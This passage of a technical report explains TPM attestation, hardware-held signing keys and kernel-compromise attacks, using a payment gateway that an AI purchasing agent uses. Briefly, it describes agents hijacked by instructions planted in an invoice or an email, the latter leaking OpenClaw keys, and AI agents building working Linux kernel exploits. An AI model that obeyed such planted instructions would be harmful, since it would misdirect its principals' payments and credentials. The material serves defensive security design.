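The match also doesn't show that the gateway enforces a sensible policy. The 5,000-euro limit is probably in a configuration file separate from the program. If the kernel measures only the program, an intruder can raise the limit to 500,000 without changing any hash. The company can have the policy file measured too, but then each new supplier on the list changes the measurement and requires a new reference value. It would be more practical for the gateway program to check that the finance manager has signed a supplier list before accepting it. The program's measurement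 would then cover the check, and the list could change every day without requiring a new reference value.

Attestation gives the bank a reason beyond the signer's word to trust the policy version in a signed order. If the bank knows that the machine loaded an audited gateway that fills in this field only after applying the policy, the field is good evidence that the policy was applied, as long as the running program has not been altered.

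### The cuckoo attack

All of this assumes that the TPM that answered is inside the machine the bank is dealing with. Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008) showed how an attacker can exploit this assumption. Malware on the victim's machine forwards the challenge to a computer the attacker owns. That computer has a genuine TPM and has loaded approved software, so it returns a valid quote, which the malware presents as the victim machine's. Parno named this the *cuckoo attack*, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

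Every check on the quote succeeds. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the key belongs to some genuine TPM, but not where that TPM is. Parno expressed the problem in formal logic and derived the contradiction that the same machine is both trusted and untrusted. The faulty assumption was that a computer always correctly reports which TPM it contains.

Cutting the machine off from the network doesn't work, because the attacker owns the other TPM and can attack its hardware at leisure to extract the private key. Malware that carries this key can imitate the TPM without any connection. Demanding a quick answer doesn't work well either, because TPMs at the time took half a second or more to sign, long enough for a signal at the speed of light to circle the earth about four times.

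Parno considered several ways to establish which TPM is in the machine:

| Remedy | Weakness |
|---|---|
| A special port wired directly to the TPM | Manufacturers would have to agree on new hardware |
| A button that starts trusted code, which then opens a secure connection to the TPM | Malware can still deceive a user who connects the checking device before pressing the button |
| A hash of the TPM's public key printed on the case | The user has to type in a long string, and an attacker with access to the case could replace the label |
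| Firmware that displays the TPM's identity at start-up | The user has to restart the machine, and many motherboards did not protect their firmware well enough |
| A certificate from a third party that links the TPM to the machine | The third party has to solve the same problem first |

Parno judged the special port the most secure and the printed hash the best of the options that manufacturers could realistically adopt.

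A company setting up its own gateway has an easier task than a traveller at an unfamiliar computer, because it can read the TPM's key during installation, before the machine goes online, and register that key with the bank. The bank would then reject a quote from the attacker's own TPM. The protocols in the Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) do not establish that the right TPM is in the right device. For that, the document points to *platform certificates*, which are signed statements about a particular device and its components. They are a form of Parno's third-party remedy, so they are only as reliable as the issuer's knowledge of what is in the device.

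Registering the key doesn't stop an attacker from using the company's own TPM. In *Catching the Cuckoo*, Fink, Sherman and colleagues consider an impostor machine that forwards challenges to the genuine one. They propose to detect the forwarding by timing a long series of quotes with a smart card. From their measurements, they calculated that the impostor would need a link of at least 14.8 gigabits per second to escape detection. But they timed the link between the TPM and the operating system separately from the link to the smart card, and never tested the whole path. The times also fell into separate clusters, which they took as a sign that false alarms were likely. Their margin was about 0.8 milliseconds for a whole series. Ordinary internet delays vary by more than that, so the method could hardly work for a bank that reaches the gateway over the internet.

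Two computers can tie the quote to their connection, which works better than timing. The gateway can create a key for an encrypted connection and include a hash of that key in the quote. An impostor could forward the quote but could not read or send messages over that connection. This requires the genuine gateway to keep its connection key secret and never include a hash of anyone else's key in a quote.

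### Sokolov's experiment: tying a quote to an action

Payment orders have the same problem. The gateway signs the order with its payment key, while the TPM signs the quote with its attestation key. An intruder who had copied the payment key could sign an order on a laptop and attach a quote from the real gateway. The company could prevent this by letting the TPM use the payment key only when the PCRs have approved values. Alternatively, it could put a hash of the action in the quote.

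Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried the second method on an *action evidence package*, a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what happened. The test ran on one workstation with swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM. Sokolov simulated a measured boot with four PCRs, one of which held a stand-in for the measurement of the agent's AI model. The hash of the action's outcome went into the quote together with the nonce. A simple verifier then checked the signature, the nonce and the PCR values in four cases:

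| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A quote from the approved state with a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A quote taken after a different model measurement went into the PCR | Contested: the signature was valid, but the PCR values were wrong |
| The quote from the first case, replayed against a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome presented with the quote from the first case | Rejected |

If the gateway did this with the supplier payment, nobody could attach a quote made for 4,800 euros to an order for 48,000.

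Sokolov calls the result "a feasibility demonstration on emulated hardware, not a hardware-rooted guarantee". Anyone who controls the workstation can read the emulated TPM's keys and forge quotes. The action record was artificial, and the "model measurement" was a hash of a label, not of an actual model. The verdicts were predictable because they follow from how signatures and hashes work, but the test provides evidence that existing tools can carry out the procedure from start to finish.

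The forgery case was also an easy one, because the forger had only an old quote. A program with access to the TPM can request a new quote and supply any hash. If an intruder took over the gateway after start-up, the TPM would sign a quote covering a forged outcome, and the PCR values would still match. In a later internet draft, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (2026), Sokolov accepts that even a hardware TPM would prove only that someone supplied the hash, and that the truth of the record depends on the program that wrote it.

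The draft also reports a test with Veraison, an open-source verifier, again using an imitation TPM. Veraison approved a good quote and rejected two bad ones, one with a different outcome in the PCR and one with an altered byte. But its standard TPM procedure never compared the nonce in the quote with the nonce it had sent, so an old quote could have passed, although Sokolov did not submit one. At the bank, an intruder could then replace the gateway's software, restart the machine and keep presenting a quote from the week before. Sokolov notes that this was a community-maintained reference procedure rather than a service in commercial use, and recommends that verifiers compare the nonces explicitly.

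The Veraison test put the outcome into a PCR. Every new payment would change the register, so no fixed list of reference values could contain the right one. Sokolov therefore gave the verifier the expected value in advance. For real use, the draft proposes that the verifier start from the approved pre-payment value, apply the extend rule to the new record and compare the result with the quote.

### Attesting the agent's model and policy

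Some researchers want to attest the agent as well as the gateway. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, ties an agent's identity to a TPM or similar hardware and to an approved model and policy. The agent can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its configuration matches an enrolled one without revealing the model. A prototype took about 187 milliseconds to create a proof and less than 5 to check it. Messous (2026) proposes a related format, in which a company's agent would attest a hash of its model and its data retention policy before using a protected service.

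These proposals are hardest to apply when a company rents its model from a provider. The model runs in the provider's data centre, where the company's TPM cannot measure it, so the provider would have to supply the evidence.

Damodaran also states that the protocol doesn't detect when someone replaces or retrains a model after enrolment, or when an agent follows instructions planted in its input. If an agent's behaviour has changed in one of these ways, the draft calls its valid attestation a "false signal" of continuity. For example, if the purchasing agent follows instructions in the small print of the supplier's invoice and requests the wrong payment, the hashes of its model and policy don't change.

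## What does keeping the signing key in hardware add?

If the gateway stores its signing key in a file, anyone who can read the file can copy the key and sign payment orders on another computer. A quote doesn't prevent this. A security chip can generate the key itself and never release it in usable form.

### Signing with a key that nobody can read

With a TPM, the procedure is as follows:

1. The gateway sends the TPM a description of the key it wants, including what the key may do, whether anyone may copy it to another TPM, and the conditions for using it.
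2. The TPM generates the key pair with its own random number generator.
3. It encrypts the private half with a parent key that stays inside the chip, and returns the encrypted result along with the public half. The gateway saves both to disk.
4. When the gateway needs to sign, it loads the encrypted key back into the TPM and receives a *handle*, a number that stands for the loaded key.
5. The gateway sends the handle and the hash of the order for 4,800 euros, and the TPM returns a signature.

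A typical TPM has room for only five to ten loaded keys, so keys are stored encrypted on the disk until they are needed. Copying them is pointless because no other TPM can decrypt them. Secure elements usually keep keys in their own memory, and HSMs may use either method.

Programs can use all three through *PKCS#11*, a standard programming interface for key-holding devices. The gateway opens a session, usually with a PIN, looks up the key, gets a handle to it and requests a signature. The handle is valid only in that session. Sambrook and Sovio developed their signing system with a program that imitates an HSM, then moved it to a physical TPM by changing one library path. The TPM's library offered only public-key pairs, so they could not rely on the chip for secret-key encryption.

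### Convincing the bank

A signature made in a chip looks the same as one made with a key file. To tell them apart, the bank needs *key attestation*, a signed statement about the key. As Microsoft's *Key Attestation* explains, the TPM's attestation key signs the payment key's properties, including that it cannot leave the TPM. If the bank already trusts the attestation key, it can conclude that any signature by the payment key comes from that TPM.

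The statement covers the key's public half, its attributes and a hash of its conditions of use. When the company registers its payment key, the bank can check that the public half matches, that the TPM has marked the key as fixed to this chip, and that the conditions are the ones the bank expects. The bank needs to check each key only once, because nobody can change these properties afterwards. Microsoft's *TPM Key Attestation* describes how administrators can use the same check to decide which devices can join a company network.

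A company that already has a payment key in a file may prefer to import it into the TPM to avoid registering a new one with the bank. The TPM then protects its own copy, but it can't protect copies in old backups or on a former employee's laptop. A TPM won't mark an imported key as fixed to the chip, so anyone who checks the attestation can see the difference. Importing one key into several machines makes the problem worse. According to tpm2-software (2020), the documentation of an open-source TPM project, a shared attestation key is only as strong as the process for copying it and the storage on each machine. If the company has to revoke the shared key, it must set up every machine again.

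### Conditions on using the key

The TPM can refuse to sign unless certain conditions hold. It stores them with the key as a single hash, the *policy digest*. To use the key, the gateway opens a session whose digest starts at zero and asks the TPM to run one check after another. Each check extends the digest, much as a measurement extends a PCR. For a check on PCR values, the calculation is:

new digest = H(old digest || code for "PCR check" || PCR list || H(PCR values))

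If the final result equals the digest stored with the key, the TPM signs.

| Condition | What the TPM checks | Weak point for a gateway that runs unattended |
|---|---|---|
| PCR values | The recorded measurements match the approved ones | A software update changes them, but tampering in memory does not |
| Password | The caller knows it; too many wrong guesses cause a lockout | The gateway needs the password at hand, so an intruder may find it there |
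| Counter | A number in the TPM that can only rise is still within a limit | An ordinary counter does not rise by itself when the key signs |
| Signed policy | A named authority has signed the current set of conditions | A thief with the authority's key can approve malicious software |

A policy can combine several of these conditions and can also require outside approval of one exact command. But a TPM has no condition for a limit such as "at most 5,000 euros". It receives only the hash of the order and can't work out the amount from that.

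Engineers use the word *sealing* for two arrangements that protect the key very differently. In one, the TPM stores a secret and releases it to the operating system when the conditions hold. This suits a disk password, which the operating system needs anyway. But if the company seals its payment key this way, the key sits in ordinary memory after every successful start, and malware can copy it. A gateway should use the other arrangement, in which the signing key stays in the TPM and the TPM uses it only when the conditions hold.

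### Surviving a software update

Suppose the payment key's policy requires b952, the PCR value that the approved software produces. On Tuesday the company installs a kernel with a security fix. After the restart the PCR holds e06b, so the TPM won't use the key and the supplier doesn't get its 4,800 euros. As wolfSSL's *TPM 2.0 Sealing Policies with wolfTPM* says, this is expected behaviour.

The company can't edit the policy, because the digest is a permanent part of the key. It could reinstall the old kernel, which would bring back b952 but also the security flaw. Or it could create a new key after every update and register each one with the bank.

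A *signed policy* avoids both. The digest stored with the key depends on the public key of a signing authority, such as the company's release team, instead of on particular PCR values. An update then works like this:

1. Before the update, the release team calculates the PCR value that the new kernel will produce. systemd, the software that manages start-up on most Linux systems, includes a tool that does this for a kernel image and can sign the result.
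2. The team signs a policy requiring e06b and installs it alongside the new kernel.
3. After the restart, the gateway gives the TPM the policy and its signature.
4. The TPM confirms that the register holds e06b and that the authority signed this policy. It then replaces the session's digest with one that depends only on the authority, and this matches the digest stored with the key.

The key and its digest stay the same throughout, as tpm2-tools' *tpm2_policyauthorize(1)* explains, so the bank doesn't need to register anything. If the team forgets to sign the policy in time, payments stop until it signs, but nobody loses the key.

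The weakness of signed policies is that old signatures remain valid. *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption* (Planas, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this on openSUSE, a Linux distribution that used signed policies to protect disk passwords. The policy file was on an unencrypted part of the disk. An attacker could copy it together with the matching kernel, wait until someone published a flaw in that kernel, and then put both back. The TPM would accept the old policy. Replacing the authority's key and enrolling the machines again would fix this, but signed policies are supposed to avoid that sort of work.

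openSUSE now prefers to store the current policy in the TPM's own memory, protected by a recovery PIN. An update overwrites the old policy, so restoring old files achieves nothing. The necessary command entered the TPM standard in 2016, and some older chips lack it. A counter offers another solution: each signed policy can require that the counter is no higher than, say, 7, and the company raises it to 8 once the new kernel works.

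Whoever can approve a policy also becomes part of the trusted computing base. Planas mentions that the signing key can be stored on the encrypted part of the same machine. That is reasonable protection against theft of a switched-off laptop. It would be a poor choice for a payment gateway, because an intruder on the running machine could use the key to approve a malicious gateway. The release team should sign policies on a separate machine.

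### What a thief loses

An intruder who copies the gateway's whole disk and memory gets an encrypted key, a handle that refers to the key, and perhaps a password, none of which can produce a signature on another computer. Software vaults offer less protection, as Sambrook and Sovio point out, because the key still has to enter ordinary memory when a program uses it.

The intruder can still try to obtain signatures on the gateway's own machine, but only until the company disconnects the machine. A stolen key file would keep working until the bank revoked the key. The intruder might try to sign many orders in advance, but each order needs a nonce from the bank, so this helps little if nonces expire quickly.

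Revocation also becomes more precise. If the company runs three gateways, each with its own key, the bank can delete one public key and the other two gateways can continue to pay suppliers. The company can permanently destroy a hardware key by erasing the TPM secret from which the key's parent key derives. With a key file, it could never be sure that it had found every copy.

If someone manages to clone a key, the rising counter that Ganesan adds to each signature can expose the clone. Suppose the gateway's last order was numbered 212 and the thief sends one numbered 213, which the bank accepts. When the real gateway then sends its own order 213, the number hasn't risen, and the bank revokes the key. So the counter detects cloning only after the bank has accepted at least one of the thief's orders, and only if the real gateway signs again. A thief who waits until after the gateway's last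 payment before a holiday can therefore delay detection until payments resume.

### Three thefts of agents' and developers' credentials

The Nx compromise of August 2025 shows that hardware keys could prevent some attacks but would still leave much exposed. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises*, attackers exploited a flaw in Nx's automated build process to steal a token for publishing packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. They used it to publish versions of Nx that searched developers' machines for credentials.

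The figures of 2,349 credentials and 1,079 machines come from GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025). The company, which searches public code for leaked secrets, found the credentials in 1,079 public repositories that the malware had created, and counted each repository as one machine. About half of the credentials still worked when it checked. The next day, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets. Wiz's *s1ngularity* separately reports more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens among the leaked data.

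Keys bound to the developers' machines would have been useless to the attackers the next day. But the most common credentials in GitGuardian's data were for GitHub, npm, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI, and many of these are tokens, strings that a program sends to a service to gain access. A TPM can encrypt a token on disk, but the program needs the plain text to use it, and malware can steal it at that point. For the full benefit, services would have to accept signatures instead of tokens, or tie each token to a hardware key. Ganesan rates the Nx theft as "blocked" under the Agent Authenticator design, which assumes that services have made this change or that a broker keeps the tokens away from the agent.

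The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 and 2026 is a harder case. According to Ganesan, citing Elastic Security Labs, the worm stole npm and GitHub tokens and used them to publish itself inside packages that its victims maintained. A hardware key would stop the worm from using a victim's account to publish from another machine, but the worm is already running on the victim's machine, where it could use the key to sign a malicious release. Ganesan's design therefore also requires a person to approve each release.

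There is less to learn from the OpenClaw leak of early 2026, because the accounts of it don't agree. Sambrook and Sovio write that OpenClaw, a popular framework for running agents, lost private keys in under five minutes after someone planted instructions in an email. The *Hacker News* story they cite has a headline about an "infostealer", malware that collects files and passwords, taking agents' sessions. In both versions, a key generated in a chip would have stayed there. But if the malware took active sessions, the thief might not have needed the key, because a service that has already logged an agent in often accepts a session token alone.

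### Delays, queues and broken motherboards

Signing with a TPM is slow. In tests by Sambrook and Sovio, one signature took about 341 milliseconds on an Infineon TPM and about 1 millisecond in software. The delay hardly matters with a single agent, because the language model usually takes longer.

When 20 agents sharing one chip signed at once, the average request took 31 seconds and 67 of 100 failed, nearly all because the agents' five-minute sessions expired while they waited for the chip. The system completed at most 0.47 requests per second, or about 1,700 an hour. That is plenty for one company's supplier bills but far too slow for a payment processor, which would buy HSMs. The chip also timed out in roughly one of every 10 to 15 attempts to create a key.

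The company cannot back up a payment key that cannot be copied. If the motherboard fails, the key is lost, and the company has to create a new one, attest to it and register it with the bank before the gateway can sign payments again. The best precaution is to register a second gateway with its own key in advance. Alternatively, the company can create a key that the TPM allows to be copied in encrypted form to another TPM. Many HSMs offer something similar for backups. If the key can be copied, however, attestation can no longer show that it is in only one device, and the bank has to trust the company's procedure for making copies.

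### Credentials that last as long as their conditions

Companies often replace software keys every few hours or days so that a stolen copy soon stops working. *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity* (Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026), a draft from the security company WinMagic sent to the IETF as an individual submission, proposes a credential with no expiry date. Its hardware key works only while certain conditions hold, such as approved software and an acceptable device state. If a condition fails, the next attempt to sign fails too, and nobody has to send the bank a revocation message.

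Before accepting such a credential, the bank would have to check that someone it trusts authorised the gateway, that the gateway can use the registered key now, that the expected conditions govern the key, and that the evidence is recent. If any check fails, the bank must reject the order. The draft requires the bank to check the conditions because a signature alone proves only that the gateway can use the key. If the bank can't see the conditions, it has to rely on the company's description of them.

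The idea works best when the conditions fail at the right moment. PCR values can't ensure this because they miss tampering in memory, so some program on the machine has to notice the problem and withdraw the key. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues concede that the conditions are "observed in software" and that a deep enough compromise could defeat this. The lack of an expiry date could therefore help an intruder who controls that software, because no deadline would force the gateway to prove itself again.

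The draft acknowledges several other gaps. A failed condition doesn't close a connection that is already open, so a bank that checks the key only at login could keep accepting orders. A follow-up draft, *Condition-Bound Keys for Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and DPoP* (Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026), proposes moving the identity check from login to each transaction. Changes outside the machine, such as the finance manager withdrawing the gateway's authority, still require a message to the bank.

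Someone who copies a virtual machine may also copy its virtual TPM, including the key it is supposed to protect from copying. Restoring an old snapshot could also reset the TPM's counters. The draft requires providers to tie the virtual TPM to one instance and prevent such rollbacks. Without these protections, the key's security depends on how well the snapshots are protected.

### Who is asking?

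These conditions all concern the state of the machine or something the caller knows. A TPM doesn't identify the program that sent a request. As Sambrook and Sovio put it, hardware alone "constrains where the key lives, not who is authorised to invoke it". The operating system can reserve access to the chip for the gateway's user account, and Ganesan proposes that the key-holding program also check which process launched the caller, but both are software controls.

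In Sambrook and Sovio's own set-up, for example, the same PKCS#11 interface lets ordinary developer tools sign with the hardware key, which is convenient for people. An agent that can run commands on that machine can use those tools too, and so get signatures without passing any of the gateway's checks. Sambrook and Sovio therefore require separate keys for people and agents.

A small program that runs under the gateway's own account could do the same with the payment key. It reads the password from the gateway's configuration file, gets a nonce from the bank and sends the TPM an order for 48,000 euros to sign. The register still holds the approved value because the gateway and the kernel haven't changed since the machine started. The counter is also within its limit, so the TPM signs the order.

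## What can an attacker do after taking over the gateway's operating system?

The company can make this kind of misuse harder by giving the gateway an account that runs nothing else. But the kernel enforces the separation between accounts, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can ignore it. This attacker can read and change any program's memory and send the TPM any command.

An attacker who takes over the gateway's operating system can't copy the signing key, but can use it for as long as the machine stays connected. This is the main limit of a gateway that relies on a TPM.

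### A correct quote for a stolen payment

Suppose the gateway's machine restarts at 02:00 on Monday with approved software, and the register reaches the expected value, b952.

1. At 09:00 the bank sends a nonce and receives a quote. The verifier finds the right value and approves the machine.
2. At 09:40 an attacker uses a flaw in the kernel to take control of it. The attacker changes only what is in memory. Nothing extends the register, so it still holds b952.
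3. At 09:45 the agent asks to pay the supplier 4,800 euros. The gateway checks the request against its policy and approves it. The attacker's code then replaces the supplier's account number with the attacker's own.
4. The code gets a nonce from the bank, writes out the order in the standard form and sends its hash to the TPM.
5. The TPM checks the conditions on the payment key. The register holds b952 and the password is right, so the TPM signs.
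6. The bank is cautious and asks for another quote before it pays. The TPM signs a new statement with the new nonce and b952, and the verifier approves the machine again.
7. The bank sends 4,800 euros to the attacker. The attacker's code records in the gateway's log that the supplier received the money.

The order passes the bank's checks on the signature, the key, the expiry time and the nonce. Only the bank's own rules could stop it, for example if the bank had its own list of the company's suppliers.

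The TPM is then a *signing oracle*, meaning that it signs whatever the attacker submits, although the attacker never obtains the key. The attacker could just as easily have requested 48,000 euros, or many payments in a row. Even the slow chip that Sambrook and Sovio tested could sign about 1,700 orders an hour, or more than 8 million euros' worth at 4,800 euros each.

### Why sealing doesn't prevent this

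The TPM keeps signing with the payment key after someone has tampered with the gateway. The key's policy requires b952, but the TPM checks only the register for that value, and the attacker has no reason to extend the register. The password, the signed policy and the counter don't help either, because a change in the gateway's memory doesn't affect any of them.

Sealing works better for secrets that the machine needs only while it starts. Once the start-up software has read such a secret, it can extend the register with an arbitrary value. The register then no longer matches the value the secret was sealed to, so the TPM won't release the secret again until the machine restarts. The gateway can't protect the payment key this way because it needs the key all day.

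### The gap between measurement and use

In *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (2008), Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues traced the problem to the time between measuring a program and relying on the measurement. TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use", a class of flaws in which something changes after a program has checked it. When the TPM signs the payment at 09:45, the PCR still describes the gateway as it was at 02:00.

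The researchers demonstrated the gap with a small login program on a PC with a TPM. After the PC had measured and started the program, they used their control of the kernel to change one instruction in the password check. The program then accepted any wrong password, although its measurement was still correct. When they removed their kernel code, the program in memory returned to its original form, so a later inspection would have found nothing wrong. They concluded that "any hole in the OS breaks the trust," and noted that a certificate authority whose signing key depended on PCR values would be open to the same attack.

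They proposed making the PCR change whenever the measured code changes. They built a prototype with a *hypervisor*, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system and controls its access to memory. When the hypervisor detected an attempt to alter the login program's code, it caused a random value to go into the PCR. Any later quote would fail. The TPM would also stop signing with the payment key, because the PCR would no longer hold b952.

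The prototype detected all three attacks the researchers tried, but they acknowledged it would miss attacks that leave the code unchanged. For example, an attacker could alter the payee's account number, which is data, or send the gateway an input that makes it run its own instructions in a harmful order. The company would also have to trust the hypervisor, since an attacker who controlled it could turn off the monitoring.

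*Control-flow attestation* is meant to detect the second kind of attack. Asokan and Paverd describe C-FLAT, a system that hashes the path a program takes through its code and sends the result to a verifier. A prototype worked on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with the measuring component isolated from the rest of the software. Large programs have many legitimate paths, and Asokan and Paverd leave open how to scale the method up. The method would also miss a changed account number if the gateway followed the same path for both accounts.

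### What IMA and Keylime add

Linux measures applications with its *Integrity Measurement Architecture* (IMA), which continues the measured boot for as long as the machine is on. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation, when a program opens or runs a file covered by the company's rules, the kernel hashes the file, adds the hash to a log and extends a register, usually PCR 10. The log's first entry is a hash of PCRs 0 to 9, which ties it to the start-up measurements. A separate option makes the kernel refuse files that lack a valid signature or the expected hash.

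A verifier still has to check the log. Keylime, an open-source one, regularly requests the log and a fresh quote from the machine, confirms that they match, and compares the entries with a list of approved files. In tests for *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), it detected a violation in under a second and could then revoke the keys that connected the server to the network. IMA caused no noticeable slowdown, even when it measured every file that a demanding job used. SUSE, which includes Keylime in one of its Linux products, lets customers run their own scripts when a machine fails the check. The company running the gateway could use such a script to ask the bank to suspend the payment key.

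IMA can catch an attacker during the break-in. Suppose the attacker gets a malicious program onto the gateway's disk and runs it to exploit the kernel. If the company's rules cover the file, IMA records its hash in PCR 10 before the program starts, and the attacker can't remove that hash even after taking over the kernel. If the attacker deleted the log entry, the log would no longer match the register. Restarting the machine would clear the register, but the next quote would show a higher restart count.

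Keylime would still raise the alarm only at its next check, and the attacker could sign payments until then. In principle, the company could make the TPM stop signing immediately by adding PCR 10 to the payment key's conditions, so that running any unapproved program would block the key. But PCR 10 depends on the order in which programs first open their files, and this order varies from one start to the next. *PDRIMA* (2025), a paper on measuring software while it runs, mentions a protocol by Sassu and colleagues that seals keys to predictable IMA values.

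An attacker who never runs a new file can avoid detection by IMA. *TPM-Attest* (2026) describes a system that uses a TPM and IMA to detect cheating in Linux games. The researchers tried six attacks on it. The system blocked four of them, all within about 15 seconds: replacing the game's file, editing the IMA log, replaying an old report and imitating a TPM in software. The other two succeeded by changing the game's memory while it was running. No file changed, so IMA recorded nothing and PCR 10 stayed the same.

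These two attacks needed only administrator rights, not control of the kernel. Linux has a *lockdown* mode that restricts what administrators can do to the kernel and to running programs, and *TPM-Attest* recommends it. Lockdown would make sense on a payment gateway, but the kernel enforces it, so it can't restrain an attacker who already controls the kernel.

A kernel attacker can also change IMA so that it stops recording new programs or records false hashes. Several research groups have extended IMA since 2004, but *PDRIMA* points out that their versions still depend on a correct kernel. Keylime's *Attestation Security* similarly assumes that the attacker can control the machine's files and memory but not the components that produce the evidence, which for IMA include the kernel. Checking more often doesn't solve the problem, because, as Rowe explains, a shorter interval between measurement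 and decision helps only if the measuring component is sound.

IMA and Keylime also have problems when the kernel is intact. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected system updates caused false alarms and five weaknesses let attackers escape detection. Automatically generated lists of approved files reduced these problems. *PRA-TLS* proposes its own way to attest running applications, but it also assumes that nobody can modify the kernel after it starts.

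### Before and after the takeover

The table covers the case where the company created the payment key inside the TPM and the attacker has full control of the kernel but no physical access.

| Property | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Key secrecy | The private key never leaves the TPM | Still true |
| Choice of what is signed | The gateway chooses | The attacker chooses |
| Truth of inputs | The gateway receives the agent's request unaltered, although the invoice behind it may be false | The attacker can change the request, the invoice data or the supplier list before the gateway reads them |
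| Policy enforcement | The gateway applies the 5,000-euro cap and the supplier list | Only the bank's own rules still apply |
| Completeness of logs | The gateway records every decision | The attacker can leave out or invent new entries; earlier ones are safe only if a copy or hash is elsewhere |
| Freshness of attestation | The quote is new and its measurements describe the software in use | The quote is new, but its measurements no longer describe what is in memory |
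| Availability | Payments go out while the machine and its connection work | The attacker can stop payments at any time |

The attacker can also delete the encrypted key file from the disk. The company would then have to register a new key with the bank, unless it has a backup of the file. The backup works only with the original TPM.

### Recovering the gateway

Since the attacker can't take the key away, the company can end the misuse by taking back the machine. A careful recovery could go like this:

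1. The company disconnects the gateway and asks the bank to suspend the payment key and cancel any unused nonces. Otherwise, the attacker could still submit orders signed in advance.
2. The company compares its invoices with the bank's record of payments, because the gateway's own log may be false.
3. An administrator starts the machine from a clean disk and installs a kernel that fixes the flaw. Installing it from the running system would give the attacker a chance to interfere.
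4. The administrator switches the power off and on, so that the machine measures its software again.
5. The verifier removes the old kernel's hash from its list and checks a new quote.
6. The company replaces the passwords and access tokens that were in the gateway's memory, and the bank reactivates the payment key.

The full power cycle matters because Linux can also do a "soft" restart, in which the running kernel loads the next one directly. According to the IMA documentation, this skips the usual hardware initialisation and doesn't reset the PCRs. It also means that the attacker's kernel loads its own replacement.

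A proper restart removes anything that existed only in memory. If the attacker altered the kernel or the gateway program on disk, the new measurements will show it. They won't show changes to files that nobody measures, such as an unsigned configuration file, so the company should restore those from a clean copy. If the kernel still has the same flaw, the attacker can use it to get back in.

### SolarWinds

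A restart doesn't help when the approved software is malicious. SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion product monitors corporate networks. In 2020, intruders had access to the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. When a build began, their malware replaced one source file with a version that contained a back door, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, and estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed them. The security firm FireEye discovered the back door that December.

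The intruders did not need to steal the signing key to get valid signatures, because the company's release process signed whatever the build system produced. The process acted as a signing oracle, so storing the key in an HSM would have made no difference.

Attestation has the same weakness, because the verifier's reference values come from the people who build the software. If intruders altered the payment gateway's build like this, the release team would publish the malicious version's hash as the approved one. The machine would then pass every check from its first start, and a quote would describe its software accurately. One defence is to have two separate teams compile the same source code and compare the hashes. This works only if the build always produces identical output, and it doesn't detect malicious code already in the source.

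### How likely is a kernel takeover?

Finding and exploiting kernel flaws has become cheap. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents had built working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws at a cost of about $1,280 each. These exploits let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. OpenAI says that it also patched the flaws, although a third of them were already under public discussion (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*). Some attacks don't require an account on the machine. *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a networking flaw that Anthropic exploited to run commands with full rights on certain servers, at a time when two major Linux distributions had no fix. These reports don't show how likely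 a particular company is to be compromised, but it would be unwise to design a payment gateway on the assumption that its kernel never will be.

### Smaller kernels

The simplest way to reduce the risk is to give the attacker less code to exploit. According to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), OpenAI's agents concentrated on 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the Linux kernel's code, which puts the whole kernel at about 40 million lines. A payment gateway needs very little of that code, so the company can leave out Bluetooth, sound and most file systems.

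The OpenAI results suggest that exposing less of the kernel to attack helps a lot. OpenNET reports that only 21 of the exploits gave full control in the hardened environment of a Google security contest, which limits exposure in this way. That is about 2% of the 948 that worked on typical systems. Still, an attacker needs only one working exploit, and exploits written specifically for the hardened system might succeed more often.

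A company could go further and use a kernel such as seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that the code matches its specification. But the gateway also needs network drivers, encryption libraries and a way to update itself. On seL4 these run as separate programs outside the kernel, so a flaw in one doesn't necessarily expose the others. Assembling and maintaining all this is probably realistic for a company that sells gateways, but not for one that only needs a gateway to pay its suppliers.

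### Dynamic launch and Flicker

Another approach is to keep the large operating system but exclude it from the signing. Some processors support a *dynamic launch*, in which they pause the operating system, start a small program in isolation and have the TPM measure it. AMD provides this through its SKINIT instruction, and Intel through its Trusted Execution Technology (TXT).

McCune, Parno and colleagues (2008), in *Flicker*, used dynamic launch to run one sensitive task at a time. Applied to the payment gateway, their method would work as follows:

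1. The operating system saves its state and gives the processor the address of a small block of code, at most 64 kilobytes.
2. The processor turns off interrupts and debugging and stops other devices from accessing that memory directly.
3. The TPM resets PCR 17 to zero, and the processor sends it the code to measure. An ordinary restart gives PCR 17 a different starting value, and no software can reset it to zero without another dynamic launch.
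4. The code runs alone. PCR 17 now has the right value, so the TPM releases the payment key to it.
5. The code checks the order against the policy and signs it. It then erases the key from memory and extends PCR 17, so that the operating system can't ask for the key.
6. The operating system resumes and sends the signed order to the bank.

An attacker who controls the kernel can still submit orders, but can't change the code that checks them without changing PCR 17, so the policy check is protected as well as the key. An order for 48,000 euros would fail the check. So would a payment to the attacker's account, provided the code accepts only a supplier list signed by the finance manager.

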